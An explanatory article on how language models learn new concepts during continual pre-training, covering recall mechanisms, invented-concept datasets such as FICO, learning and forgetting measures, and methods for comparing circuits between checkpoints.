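# How large language models acquire concepts during continual pre-training on new domain data

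## What is continual pre-training, and what is a concept inside a language model?

Continual pre-training is the further training of an already trained language model on new text, such as medical articles, program code or recent news. The model is still trained to predict what comes next in a text, as it was in its original training. The new text usually contains things that were rare or absent in the original data, such as a new drug or a specialised technical term. Training changes the model's weights (the millions or billions of adjustable numbers that determine its output) until the model can complete sentences about those things. Explaining what exactly has changed requires knowing how a language model turns text into a prediction and what "concept" can mean in a system made of weights and vectors.

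### From text to a prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position in a text, it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. For example, three candidate tokens with logits of 4, 2 and 1 receive probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a higher logit for the right answer makes it more probable only if the competing logits rise less. During training, an algorithm compares the probabilities with the token that follows in the text and adjusts the model's weights to make that token more probable.

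Almost all the language models in this research are transformers, a design that processes text in a stack of layers. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the computation as a running sum. The model first looks up a token embedding, a learned vector for each token. Every layer then adds two further vectors to it:

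new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + feed-forward output

Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. The hidden state is its value for one token at one layer.

Each layer has several attention heads, which are the only components that move information from one position in the text to another. A head assigns a weight to the current position and to each earlier one, then adds a weighted mix of their transformed vectors to the current position. A feed-forward layer (many papers write "MLP") processes each position separately. It multiplies the hidden state by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The vector between the two matrices is typically four times as wide as the hidden state, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). Normalisation steps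 rescale the hidden state to keep its values within a steady range.

After the last layer, the model computes a logit for each vocabulary token by taking the dot product of the final hidden state and that token's output embedding, which is a learned vector. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) writes the probability of token y after context x as proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)), where λ(x) is the final hidden state and γ(y) is the output embedding. Training can therefore raise a correct answer's logit by changing the hidden state or the answer's output embedding.

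Hidden states from intermediate layers have the same length as the final one, so researchers can also compare them with the output embeddings and list the tokens that score highest at each layer. Geva and colleagues warn that this gives only an approximation, especially in early layers.

### Initial pre-training, continual pre-training and fine-tuning

Initial pre-training starts from random weights and uses a very large, mixed body of text. Continual pre-training starts from weights that [already reflect earlier training], as *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts* (2026) explains. Both use plain, unlabelled text. Fine-tuning, in its common supervised form, uses a smaller set of curated examples, often questions paired with the answers a developer wants. It mostly shapes how a model responds.

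Developers continue training for practical reasons. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, 2026) lists specialist terminology, local language, and the need for small models that fit local rules and hardware. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (Ou, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason, which is that the world keeps changing after the cut-off date of the original data. Training from scratch would serve the same ends, but *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning, describes continual pre-training as more practical when computing power is limited.

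Doll and colleagues trained eight Qwen models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on 9.5 billion tokens of German medical text. The models had already gone through instruction tuning, a form of fine-tuning, so the team merged each adapted model with its original version to preserve the ability to follow instructions. Another language model rated the models' open-ended answers, and these ratings reached 90% of their total gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, compared with 3.5 billion for accuracy on multiple-choice medical questions. The difference falls just short of conventional significance (p = 0.06, with six models), but it fits the team's finding that style improved early while factuality kept improving to the end. Fluent medical prose is therefore weak evidence that a model has acquired medical concepts.

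Much of the research on mechanisms uses data that is far smaller and more artificial than a medical corpus. Ou and colleagues, for instance, trained models on template sentences about fictional people. This still counts as continual pre-training because the models started from already trained weights and were trained to predict the next token.

### How a model recalls a fact

The standard account of factual recall begins with the feed-forward layers, which hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, rewrote such a layer as

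FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V

where x is the hidden state and f the nonlinear function. Each row of K is a key, and the matching row of V is its value. The closer the hidden state lies to a key, the more of that key's value the layer adds to the residual stream.

The team sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and showed human annotators the training passages that activated each key most. The annotators found at least one recognisable pattern for every key. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly superficial, such as a shared last word, while the upper layers had more keys for topics such as television shows. The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, a value's top token matched the next token of its key's strongest example in up to 3.5% of cases, compared with 0.0004% by chance. A typical input also activated hundreds of keys per layer, so the term "memory" should not be taken to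 mean that each fact is stored in a single slot.

The 2023 study of recall traced how information moves through the whole network when a model completes a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". First, early feed-forward layers add information about the subject to the hidden state at its last token, "Music". Information about the relation, "is owned by", then reaches the final position. Finally, attention heads in later layers use the relation to extract the right attribute, "Apple", from the enriched hidden state of the subject.

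Geva and colleagues tested these steps in GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), with about 1,200 prompts for each model:

- When they stopped the final position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%.
- They also counted how many of the 50 tokens that the subject's hidden state favoured came from Wikipedia passages about that subject. In GPT-2, switching off early feed-forward layers cut this share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.
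- For 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the attention output in at least one layer already had the final answer as its top token. The figure for feed-forward layers was 31.3%.

The model completed all the prompts correctly, so the results describe successful recall of old knowledge but don't show how the mechanism forms.

*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) later distinguished attention heads that attend mainly to the subject, heads that attend mainly to the relation, and mixed heads that attend to both. Their contributions add up, and a single head may promote several wrong attributes along with the right one. In multilingual models, *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) found that feed-forward layers also play a prominent role in the extraction step. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports that the roles of these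 components vary between model families. In Qwen-based models, the earliest attention modules contribute more to recall than the feed-forward layers do. Several continual pre-training experiments use Qwen models, so the GPT-2 account is only a starting point for understanding them.

### Three senses of "concept"

In ordinary use, a concept is an abstraction over a class of things, such as *dog* or *love*. Researchers have made this measurable in three ways. We can compare them using an invented animal, the dorvin, which is a bird, can dive and lives in caves. The word first appears in the model's training data during continual pre-training.

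A concept can be defined as a set of knowledge triples, each stating one piece of knowledge as a subject, relation and object. For example, the concept "dorvin" has three triples: (dorvin, IsA, bird), (dorvin, CapableOf, dive) and (dorvin, AtLocation, cave). In *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) use concepts of this kind with fictional names. They turn each triple into an unfinished sentence, such as "A dorvin has the ability to", and measure the logit of the correct ending. They then average the logits across the triples to get one number for the concept. By this measure, a model can acquire a concept gradually, and may complete the sentence about diving long before the one about caves.

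**A direction in activation space.** The hidden state is a list of numbers, and one can picture it as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. The linear representation hypothesis holds that features, meaning recognisable patterns or concepts in the input, correspond to directions in this space. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, write the activation of a layer as

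a(x) = f₁(x)φ₁ + f₂(x)φ₂ + …

Here φ₁ is the vector of the first feature, and f₁(x) measures how strongly that feature is present in input x. After training, a sentence about dorvins might activate a new dorvin direction, or it might activate a combination of old directions for birds, diving and caves. In the second case, a search for one new feature would find nothing, even though the model handles the word well.

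The hypothesis has a strong and a weak version. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, define the strong version as the claim that all features are linear directions. They cite counterexamples, such as the circle in which some language models arrange the days of the week. The weak version claims only that some features are linear, which makes it hard to refute. Whether a feature appears linear also depends on how the researcher defines it. In a small model trained on moves of the board game Othello, linear classifiers distinguished black from white pieces with only 62–75% accuracy, but "my" pieces from "your" pieces with 99%. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and data for every such claim.

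A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The features' directions then cannot all be at right angles, so reading one feature also picks up a little of the others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that a tiny network does this when each feature is rarely active, but left open how far the result applies to real networks. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives an example with five features arranged as a pentagon in two dimensions. If two neighbouring features are active at strength 1, reading along either direction gives 1.31, of which 0.31 is interference. Large models also seem to depend on superposition. *Representational Capacity* (2026) points to the millions of features that researchers extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet, orders of magnitude more than the number of dimensions in that model's hidden state.

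**A subgraph of the computation.** One can draw a transformer as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and feed-forward layers and whose edges are the connections between them. A circuit is a small part of this graph that reproduces most of the model's behaviour on a task. Yao and colleagues define a concept circuit as a single circuit that predicts all the tested knowledge about a concept, and they keep enough high-scoring edges to preserve at least 70% of the full model's performance. If the recall account holds, the three dorvin sentences should share the early part of such a circuit, where the model assembles and enriches the name, and diverge later, where different heads extract "bird", "dive" and "cave".

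### When the three senses disagree

A model can complete triples without a simple linear structure behind them. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested whether a single linear map, plus a constant vector, can turn the hidden state of a subject, such as France, into that of its object, such as Paris. Earlier work had found that such a map fits over 80% of cases for a country's largest city but under 30% for a star's constellation. Lee and colleagues note that models had learned some relations well even though no good map was found for them, such as the relation between a company and its chief executive.

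Frequency seems to explain part of the difference. During initial pre-training, good linear maps formed consistently once the subject and object had appeared together, on average, about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. These maps describe relations, so they are only indirect evidence about whether a single concept has its own direction. Still, after training on a corpus that mentions dorvins fifty times, a model could finish all three sentences without having a linear map from "dorvin" to "cave".

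A model can also have a detectable direction for a concept without being able to complete any triples about it. A linear classifier could probably separate sentences about dorvins from other sentences before the model has trained on any of them, simply because the name is an unusual string of tokens. Lee and colleagues therefore distinguish forming a representation from using it. To show that the model uses the direction, a researcher has to change the hidden state along it and check that the output changes as predicted.

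The 70% threshold for a circuit is relative to the full model's performance. At an early checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training), the model may complete the dorvin sentences badly, and the procedure can still return a circuit that preserves 70% of that poor performance. A model might also complete all three sentences well through three circuits that barely overlap. The concept circuit would then be little more than those three combined, and finding it would not show that the model had joined the three properties into one concept.

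## How can a test show that a model has learned a new concept?

A test of learning has to show that the model could not answer correctly before the new training. This is hard with a real concept, because searching the original training data for a sentence would miss the same fact stated in other words or another language. Most experiments use invented words and people so that researchers control all the training text about them.

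A model can associate even an invented word with words it already knows. *Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of its program-generated, pronounceable non-words, "cokol", was close to "sokol", the Czech word for falcon. A simple safeguard is to test the model before training it. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025), the model scored near chance on questions about nonsense words before training.

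### Invented concepts and invented people

FICO (short for "fictional concept") is a dataset that Yao and colleagues built for continual pre-training by keeping the structure of real concepts and changing their names. They sampled 500 concrete concepts, which people can perceive directly, and 500 abstract ones. They looked up each concept in ConceptNet, a large database of everyday knowledge, and kept five kinds of relation: categories, synonyms and antonyms, parts, properties and uses, and locations. They used GPT-5 to invent the new names.

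ConceptNet often lists several objects for one relation. A dog, for example, can both run and guard a house. The team kept only one object per relation, which gives every test sentence a single correct ending. They also argue that this stops a fictional concept from being a real one under a new name. This seems only partly right, because an invented animal that barks and has a tail is still recognisably a dog, so a model could guess some of its other properties. FICO may therefore measure how a model attaches familiar properties to a new name more than how it learns an unfamiliar set of properties.

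The training data express each of 3,075 triples in 30 different sentences, for a total of 92,250 sentences and about 1.04 million tokens. The models trained on this data for ten passes, so each triple appeared about 300 times. The test has one sentence for each of 1,586 triples about 500 concepts, and uses sentence templates that never appear in training.

The other standard dataset consists of biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. They drew these attributes at random, except for the city of work, which depends on the employer. A model therefore can't infer a person's birthplace from their university, which makes guessing harder than in FICO. In the basic version, each person has one biography of six sentences, always in the same order. The biographies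 test knowledge of facts about individuals, who are not concepts in the ordinary sense. Yao and colleagues use them as unrelated text for a second stage of training, in which the model forgets some of what it learned from FICO.

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) adapted the biographies to follow learning step by step in small models trained from scratch. They wrote 25 templates for each attribute and, for each person, used 20 for training and kept five for testing. Every template mentions the name and the kind of attribute before the answer, as in "James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai". The researchers can then measure how well the model predicts "Shanghai" without first training it to answer questions.

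### The "no knowledge" baseline

A model can improve on such a test without learning anything about a particular person. It may learn only that the phrase "is a native of" comes before one of 800 cities. Zucchet and colleagues worked out the best score that such a model could reach. If an attribute has N equally likely values, a model that knows only the list gives each value a probability of 1/N, and its loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) is ln N. The baseline is the average over the six attributes:

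no-knowledge loss = (ln N₁ + ln N₂ + … + ln N₆) / 6

The dataset has 800 birthplaces, 800 current locations, 200 universities, 100 majors, 500 companies and about 75,000 possible birth dates, which gives a baseline loss of about 6.8. A model with a lower loss on the held-out templates must have learned something about individual people.

FICO has no equivalent baseline. After training, a model might favour every ending that often follows "has the ability to" in the FICO sentences, which would also raise the score of the correct ending. This is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because in a related experiment GPT-2 Large gave the correct endings an average probability of between 0.58 and 0.76, depending on which other concepts it trained on. But without a baseline, it is hard to say how much of a small improvement reflects knowledge of the concept.

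### Four ways to score an answer

Researchers can score the same completion in several ways, and each leaves something out.

| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | How often the correct token ranks first | Progress that has not yet brought the token to first place |
| Hit@5 | How often the correct token is among the top five | Its position within the five |
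| Probability | The correct token's share after the softmax | Credit for a good synonym, which counts as a wrong answer |
| Logit | The correct token's raw score | Whether competing tokens rose as well |

Accuracy and average logit can rank two models differently. Yao and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on AntiLeak, a collection of real facts too recent for existing models to have learned, and then on the biographies. They compared several ways of mixing some of the AntiLeak facts into the biography training. One method ended with 82.48% accuracy and an average logit of 16.34, while another had slightly lower accuracy (81.90%) but a higher average logit (16.81).

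The form of the question can make a much larger difference. When the team mixed in no old facts, the model ranked the correct token first in only 1.93% of open completions after the second stage. On 994 four-option multiple-choice questions, it answered 92.2% correctly after learning the facts and 40.0% after training on the biographies. Guessing would give 25%. So a model that almost never produces the correct answer may still pick it from a list more often than chance.

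### Learning degree and forgetting degree

Yao and colleagues record the logit of each triple's correct ending at three moments: before training on FICO (s₀), after it (s₁), and after further training on the biographies (s₂). They then define

learning degree = s₁ − s₀

forgetting degree = s₁ − s₂

The degree for a whole concept is the average over its triples. Here is the calculation for the dorvin, with invented logits:

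| Correct ending | s₀ | s₁ | s₂ | Learning degree | Forgetting degree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| bird | 5 | 17 | 9 | 12 | 8 |
| dive | 3 | 15 | 5 | 12 | 10 |
| cave | 4 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| **Average (the concept)** | **4** | **14** | **7** | **10** | **7** |

The averages don't show how the triples differ. The model learned "dive" as strongly as "bird" but lost more of it, and it learned "cave" only half as well.

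A positive learning degree doesn't guarantee a better answer, because competing logits may rise too. If the logit of "forest" goes from 6 to 12, "forest" is still about 7.4 times (e²) as probable as "cave", despite a learning degree of 6 for "cave". Yao and colleagues therefore repeated their main analyses for GPT-2 Large with log-probabilities, which take competitors into account, and found the same general patterns. Both degrees also include s₁, so an unusually high s₁ raises both and can affect any correlation between them.

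### Memorised wording and usable knowledge

Allen-Zhu and Li showed that a model can memorize a text yet fail to answer most questions about it. They trained a GPT-2 model from scratch on one biography per person, until it predicted the first token of each attribute with over 99% accuracy. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people and asked the same questions about the other half. It answered only 9.7% correctly, and more than half of those correct answers were birth dates, which always came straight after the name in the training text. Training on several differently worded biographies per person raised accuracy to 96.6%.

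To find out why, they trained simple classifiers to read each attribute from the model's hidden states at different points in a biography. When the model had read only the name, a classifier identified the person's employer in only about 1% of cases. Just before the text mentioned the employer, accuracy was nearly 100%. The model seems to have linked the employer to the preceding sentences and not to the person. It could continue the biography perfectly, but a question that gave only the name lacked the cues it needed.

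Held-out templates, as in FICO and the adapted biographies, guard against the simplest kind of memorisation, but they still test the same facts in similar statements. *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) reports that facts added by supervised fine-tuning remain tied to the question forms used in training. Training for 50 epochs (passes through the data) did not solve the problem, since accuracy levelled off after about 15. For a more natural test, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) created *FictionalQA*, a set of documents about fictional events, written in the style of web pages, with questions about those events. Researchers can use the same documents to check whether a model recites the text and whether it knows the facts.

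### Extending a property to related concepts

Someone who learns that a dorvin is a bird will expect it to have feathers. FICO doesn't test whether a model makes this kind of inference. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their templated completions don't test broader abstraction, interactions within a concept hierarchy, or the combination of known parts in new ways. A high learning degree shows that the model can complete facts from its training when they are reworded, but finding out whether it can do more requires other experiments.

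*Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2024) studied property inheritance, in which a new property of a category, such as birds, carries over to a member, such as sparrows. The researchers found that models were more likely to extend the property when the two were both taxonomically related and very similar. A model's correct answer about whether dorvins have feathers might thus come partly from a general resemblance between dorvins and birds.

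Sobotka and colleagues tested a related ability during continual pre-training itself. They arranged eight invented entities in a family tree with three levels. Two entities in the same lowest category shared six properties, while the most distant ones shared two. The training text stated these properties but never named the categories. One entity also had an extra property, which the text never mentioned for its closest relative. If the model had picked up the hidden categories, it should find that property more probable for the close relative than properties that belonged only to distant entities:

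induction advantage = log p(close relative's property) − average log p(distant entities' properties)

Both terms are probabilities for the same entity, averaged over 12 sentence templates, ten of which were new to the model. The team mixed the invented facts into the models' original training data, where they made up about 2–4% of the tokens. In Pythia 160M and OLMo 2 1B (160 million and 1 billion parameters), the close relative's property became clearly more probable. The difference disappeared when they removed the shared properties from the training text, which is good evidence that the models had used the hidden categories.

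Larger models memorised the facts faster but had a smaller induction advantage. The comparison covered Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and OLMo 2 models from 1 to 7 billion, all trained on the same invented data. A larger model could therefore do better on a FICO-style test and worse on this one. A smaller advantage isn't always a fault, because the text contains no statement that the close relative has the extra property, and some properties shouldn't spread. For example, two siblings rarely share a birthday. The setting is also artificial, because the invented facts appeared in every training batch. When the team spread them more thinly in early trials, the models didn't memorise them.

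### Combining and reversing new facts

If a model learns who Zinedine's closest friend is and when that friend was born, it should be able to say when Zinedine's closest friend was born. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) tested this by adding friends and enemies to the synthetic biographies. Their GPT-2 models, trained from scratch, answered about 97% of single-fact questions correctly but only about 1% of two-step questions.

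The team then added two-step statements about some of the people to the training data. With the best mix of formats, accuracy on new two-step questions about those people rose to 76%. For everyone else it stayed at about 1%, so the models hadn't learned a general way to combine facts. Similarly, in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026), continual pre-training brought only marginal gains on questions that require several facts.

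Models also have trouble with reversed questions. Lampinen and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on sentences that gave a fictional celebrity's name before the description, then asked it to pick the right name for a description from four options. Its accuracy was close to zero, worse than guessing. The model always preferred names that had appeared at the end of other training sentences, so the score reflects a bias toward familiar endings as well as a failure to reverse the fact. When the researchers put all the training sentences in the prompt instead, the model got nearly every answer right.

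The result was less extreme when the facts belonged to a larger structure. In a hierarchy of 110 categories with nonsense names, fine-tuning alone gave above-chance accuracy on reversed statements. Other sentences in the training data may have helped. For example, a model trained on "eagles have wings" might link eagles to birds even if "eagles are a type of bird" never appeared in its training data.

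*Enhancing LLM Knowledge Learning through Generalization* (2025), a study of continual pre-training, reports that rewording the training text doesn't solve the reversal problem but adding reversed sentences can. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that reversal worked in their experiments only if training had made the model predict the entity that answers the reversed question. The hidden states suggested that the model stored the two directions as separate entries. Even a model that passes a test in both directions may therefore lack a single representation of the fact.

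Some of these failures depend on whether the model has to answer in one step. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on new facts, then used reinforcement learning to train it to write out relevant facts from its training before answering. On questions that combined two facts, it did about as well as a model with all the training text in its prompt. The benefit extended to a second set of facts that the reinforcement learning had not covered, so those facts must already have been in the weights, even though direct questions had failed to retrieve them. Pure reversals remained much harder, because the model had to propose possible names and check each one against what it had learned, and it often checked them incorrectly.

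## How are circuits and features compared between checkpoints?

Completion tests show what a model can answer at each checkpoint, but not how it arrives at the answer. The simplest way to compare two checkpoints internally is to run the same sentences through both and measure how similar their hidden states are. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used the similarity of middle-layer activations to find periods of rapid change in three 1-billion-parameter models during initial pre-training. A drop in similarity shows when a layer changed, but the cause could be that the model learned grammar, that it learned new facts or that the whole activation space shifted.

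A linear classifier, or probe, can target a single property, but the model may not use that property. Probes trained separately on two checkpoints may also rely on different directions. Circuits and features allow more specific comparisons, though both have their own measurement problems.

### Scoring the connections

To find which connections in a model produce an answer, researchers compare a clean input with a corrupted one that has the same form but calls for a different answer. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) uses pairs such as "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet". Researchers also need a metric that separates the two answers. For these pairs, the metric is the probability of verbs that agree with the subject minus the probability of verbs that don't.

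Activation patching then tests one connection at a time. The researcher runs the model on the clean sentence but replaces the signal that one component sends to another with the signal from the corrupted run. If the metric falls sharply, the connection matters. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 such connections, or edges, and each needs its own run, so the method is very slow for hundreds of concepts and many checkpoints.

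Edge attribution patching, which *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) describes, estimates all these effects together. For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

(a′ᵤ − aᵤ) · ∇ᵥL

where aᵤ is u's output in the clean run, a′ᵤ is its output in the corrupted run, and ∇ᵥL is the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a tiny change in v's input. The loss L is the metric with its sign reversed. The estimate fails where the gradient is zero, even if a larger change would have a strong effect.

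Hanna and colleagues therefore introduced edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG. It blends the token embeddings of the two inputs in m steps and averages the gradient over these blends:

EAP-IG score = (a′ᵤ − aᵤ) · (1/m) · Σₖ ∇ᵥL(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1, …, m

Here x stands for the clean embeddings and x′ for the corrupted ones. The team used five steps, as Ou and colleagues did in their study of continual pre-training.

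An invented example shows the difference between plain attribution patching and EAP-IG. Suppose the loss is zero whenever an edge's activation is above 1, and rises by one for each unit below that. The activation is 3 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, so patching the edge raises the loss by 1. The gradient is zero at the clean value of 3, so plain attribution patching gives the edge a score of 0. If the activation changes linearly across the five blends, its values are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is −1 at the first of these and zero at the others, so it averages −0.2. Multiplying this by the change in activation, −3, gives an EAP-IG score of 0.6, which is still below the true effect of 1 but closer to it than 0.

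For concept circuits, Yao and colleagues use the logit of the correct ending minus that of a wrong one taken from another concept, for example "dive" minus "bark". Their description of the corrupted input is incomplete. They describe replacing the correct object with the wrong one, but the object isn't part of the unfinished sentence "A dorvin has the ability to", so changing only the object would leave every activation the same and make all the scores zero. A natural choice would be to change the concept's name, as Hanna and colleagues do when they replace "Tirana, the capital of" with "Brasilia, the capital of". A different corrupted input can produce a different circuit.

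### Choosing the subgraph

The next step is to rank the edges by the absolute value of their scores. This keeps edges that work against the correct answer as well as edges that support it. The researcher then picks a subgraph and tests it by running the model on clean inputs while every edge outside the subgraph carries its corrupted activation. Hanna and colleagues measure the result as

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

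where m is now the circuit's score on the metric, b is the full model's score on clean inputs and b′ its score on corrupted ones. If the full model scores 10 on clean inputs and −2 on corrupted ones, a circuit that scores 7 has a faithfulness of 9/12, or 0.75.

Ou and colleagues keep a fixed number of top-ranked edges for each model: 8,000 for GPT-2 Small, 20,000 for GPT-2 Medium, and 50,000 for both TinyLlama and Phi-1.5. They chose these numbers so that the circuits would keep over 70% of the full model's performance. The circuits are large, with about a quarter of all edges in GPT-2 Small, whereas Hanna and colleagues aimed to keep at least 85% of performance with 1–2% of the edges. Yao and colleagues instead take the smallest set of top-ranked edges that keeps 70% of the model's average logit difference for a concept, so the number of edges varies between concepts and checkpoints.

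The rule for setting circuit size affects what a comparison can show. Suppose a concept needs 3,000 edges to reach the 70% threshold at an early checkpoint and 5,000 at a later one. Under the 70% rule, the circuit has grown. With a fixed count of 8,000 edges, both circuits are the same size, and only the choice of edges and their scores can differ. A fixed count makes it easier to compare the structure of circuits, but one checkpoint's circuit may reproduce the model's behaviour much better than another's.

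### Measuring the shape of a circuit

Yao and colleagues describe each circuit with four standard measures from graph theory. The table gives each measure for a toy circuit with four components, A to D. A, B and C all connect to one another, and D connects only to A. The calculation ignores the direction of the connections.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Toy circuit | Intended meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
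| Density | Existing edges divided by possible edges | 4/6 = 0.67 | Redundant connections |
| Mean k-core | For each node, find the largest k such that it belongs to a group in which everyone has at least k neighbours; average over nodes | (2 + 2 + 2 + 1)/4 = 1.75 | Resistance to disruption |
| Eigenvector centrality | Give each node a score proportional to the sum of its neighbours' scores; take the standard deviation | 0.12 | Concentration in a few hubs |
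| Global efficiency | Average of 1 divided by the shortest distance, over all pairs of nodes | 5/6 = 0.83 | Easy flow of information |

These measures are not independent. Adding an edge between B and D raises the density to 0.83, the mean k-core to 2 and the global efficiency to 0.92. Under the 70% rule, a rise in all three may therefore mean only that the circuit needs more edges. The intended meanings of the measures also come from the study of other networks. A dense circuit might contain redundant routes, or it might spread one computation over many connections that are all necessary.

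Both teams compare circuits directly using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits with 100 edges each and 60 in common have a similarity of 60/140, or 0.43. Some overlap arises by chance. Two random selections of 8,000 edges from GPT-2 Small would have a similarity of about 0.14 on average. A difference in size also limits the similarity, so a circuit of 50 edges can't have a similarity above 0.5 with one of 100.

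Ou and colleagues also measure how evenly importance is spread over a circuit's edges. They divide each edge's absolute EAP-IG score by the total to get a share P(e), and then calculate the circuit entropy:

H = −Σ P(e) ln P(e)

Four edges with equal shares of 0.25 have an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural). If the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy falls to 0.94, so a lower value means that a few edges dominate. Entropy also depends on the number of edges, and eight edges with equal shares would have an entropy of 2.08. Because the edge count is fixed, a fall in entropy during training can't be due to the circuit having fewer edges.

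### How stable are the circuits?

A circuit is an estimate based on a sample of prompts, and another sample may give a different circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested this on GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, using three simple tasks such as choosing the right verb form. They used the bootstrap to make 100 new datasets, drawing prompts at random from the original set with repeats allowed, and extracted a circuit from each. The circuits had an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.56, which for circuits of equal size means sharing about 72% of their edges. Similarity rose to about 0.8 when they generated fresh data or rephrased the prompts instead. The Llama circuits varied more than the GPT-2 circuits.

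The method's settings sometimes had an even larger effect. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, two versions of EAP-IG found circuits of 28 and 10 edges for the same task. The versions differed in how they combined scores across prompts and in what they substituted for removed activations. The two circuits reproduced the model's answers about equally well but shared only three edges, a similarity of 0.086. Circuits this small may be less stable than those of Ou and colleagues, which have thousands of edges.

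Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average similarity across bootstrap resamples is above 0.8. Comparisons between checkpoints need a similar standard, because a difference between two checkpoints may be noise from the extraction unless it is larger than the differences between repeated extractions at one checkpoint.

Concept circuits are especially prone to sampling error because each one seems to be identified from only that concept's sentences in the FICO test set, which has about three per concept. Random errors of this kind tend to weaken a correlation across 500 concepts, so the average trends could still be sound, but it is much harder to draw reliable conclusions about any single concept's circuit.

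**Circuits can depend on wording.** Sentences about a concept also differ in form, which causes a problem that more data may not solve. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences that tested verb agreement in GPT-2 Small. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. This doesn't necessarily contradict the similarity of 0.8 for rephrased prompts, because Méloux and colleagues averaged scores over whole datasets. An average over many templates can be stable even if the model doesn't use the resulting circuit for any single sentence. A dorvin circuit could be an average of this kind.

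A structural difference between two circuits does not always mean a new mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, a copying task. The model saw a sequence such as A B C D, then some other tokens, then A B C again, and had to predict D. The tokens came from four frequency bands, from less common to very common words, and each band produced a visibly different circuit. Yet the edges specific to one band also improved performance on the others, and in every model above 70 million parameters, the edges common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

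To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the team trained small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different components, and the tests did tell them apart. This suggests that testing one checkpoint's circuit on the other is a simple safeguard when comparing checkpoints. Ou and colleagues compared checkpoints in this way when they applied circuit structures from several key checkpoints throughout training.

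When Yao and colleagues raised their threshold from 70% to 80%, most of their results barely changed. For example, the correlation between density and learning degree rose from 0.45 to 0.47. But the correlation for eigenvector centrality fell from 0.44 to 0.32, so claims about hubs are less secure. The same measures on random topologies, used as a baseline, had correlations below 0.08 in absolute value, which suggests that the circuits carry some information about learning.

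A percentage threshold can also be misleading when the full model barely distinguishes the right answer from the wrong one, because the denominator of the faithfulness formula is then close to zero and magnifies small fluctuations. For one sentence that Wu and colleagues examined, a circuit with 31 edges came within 27% of the full model's behaviour, but some larger circuits had errors about 80 times the size of that behaviour. A rule that picks the smallest adequate circuit would have stopped at 31 edges. The same could happen at an early checkpoint, before the model has learned much about a concept. Averaging over several sentences reduces this risk, but three sentences may not be enough.

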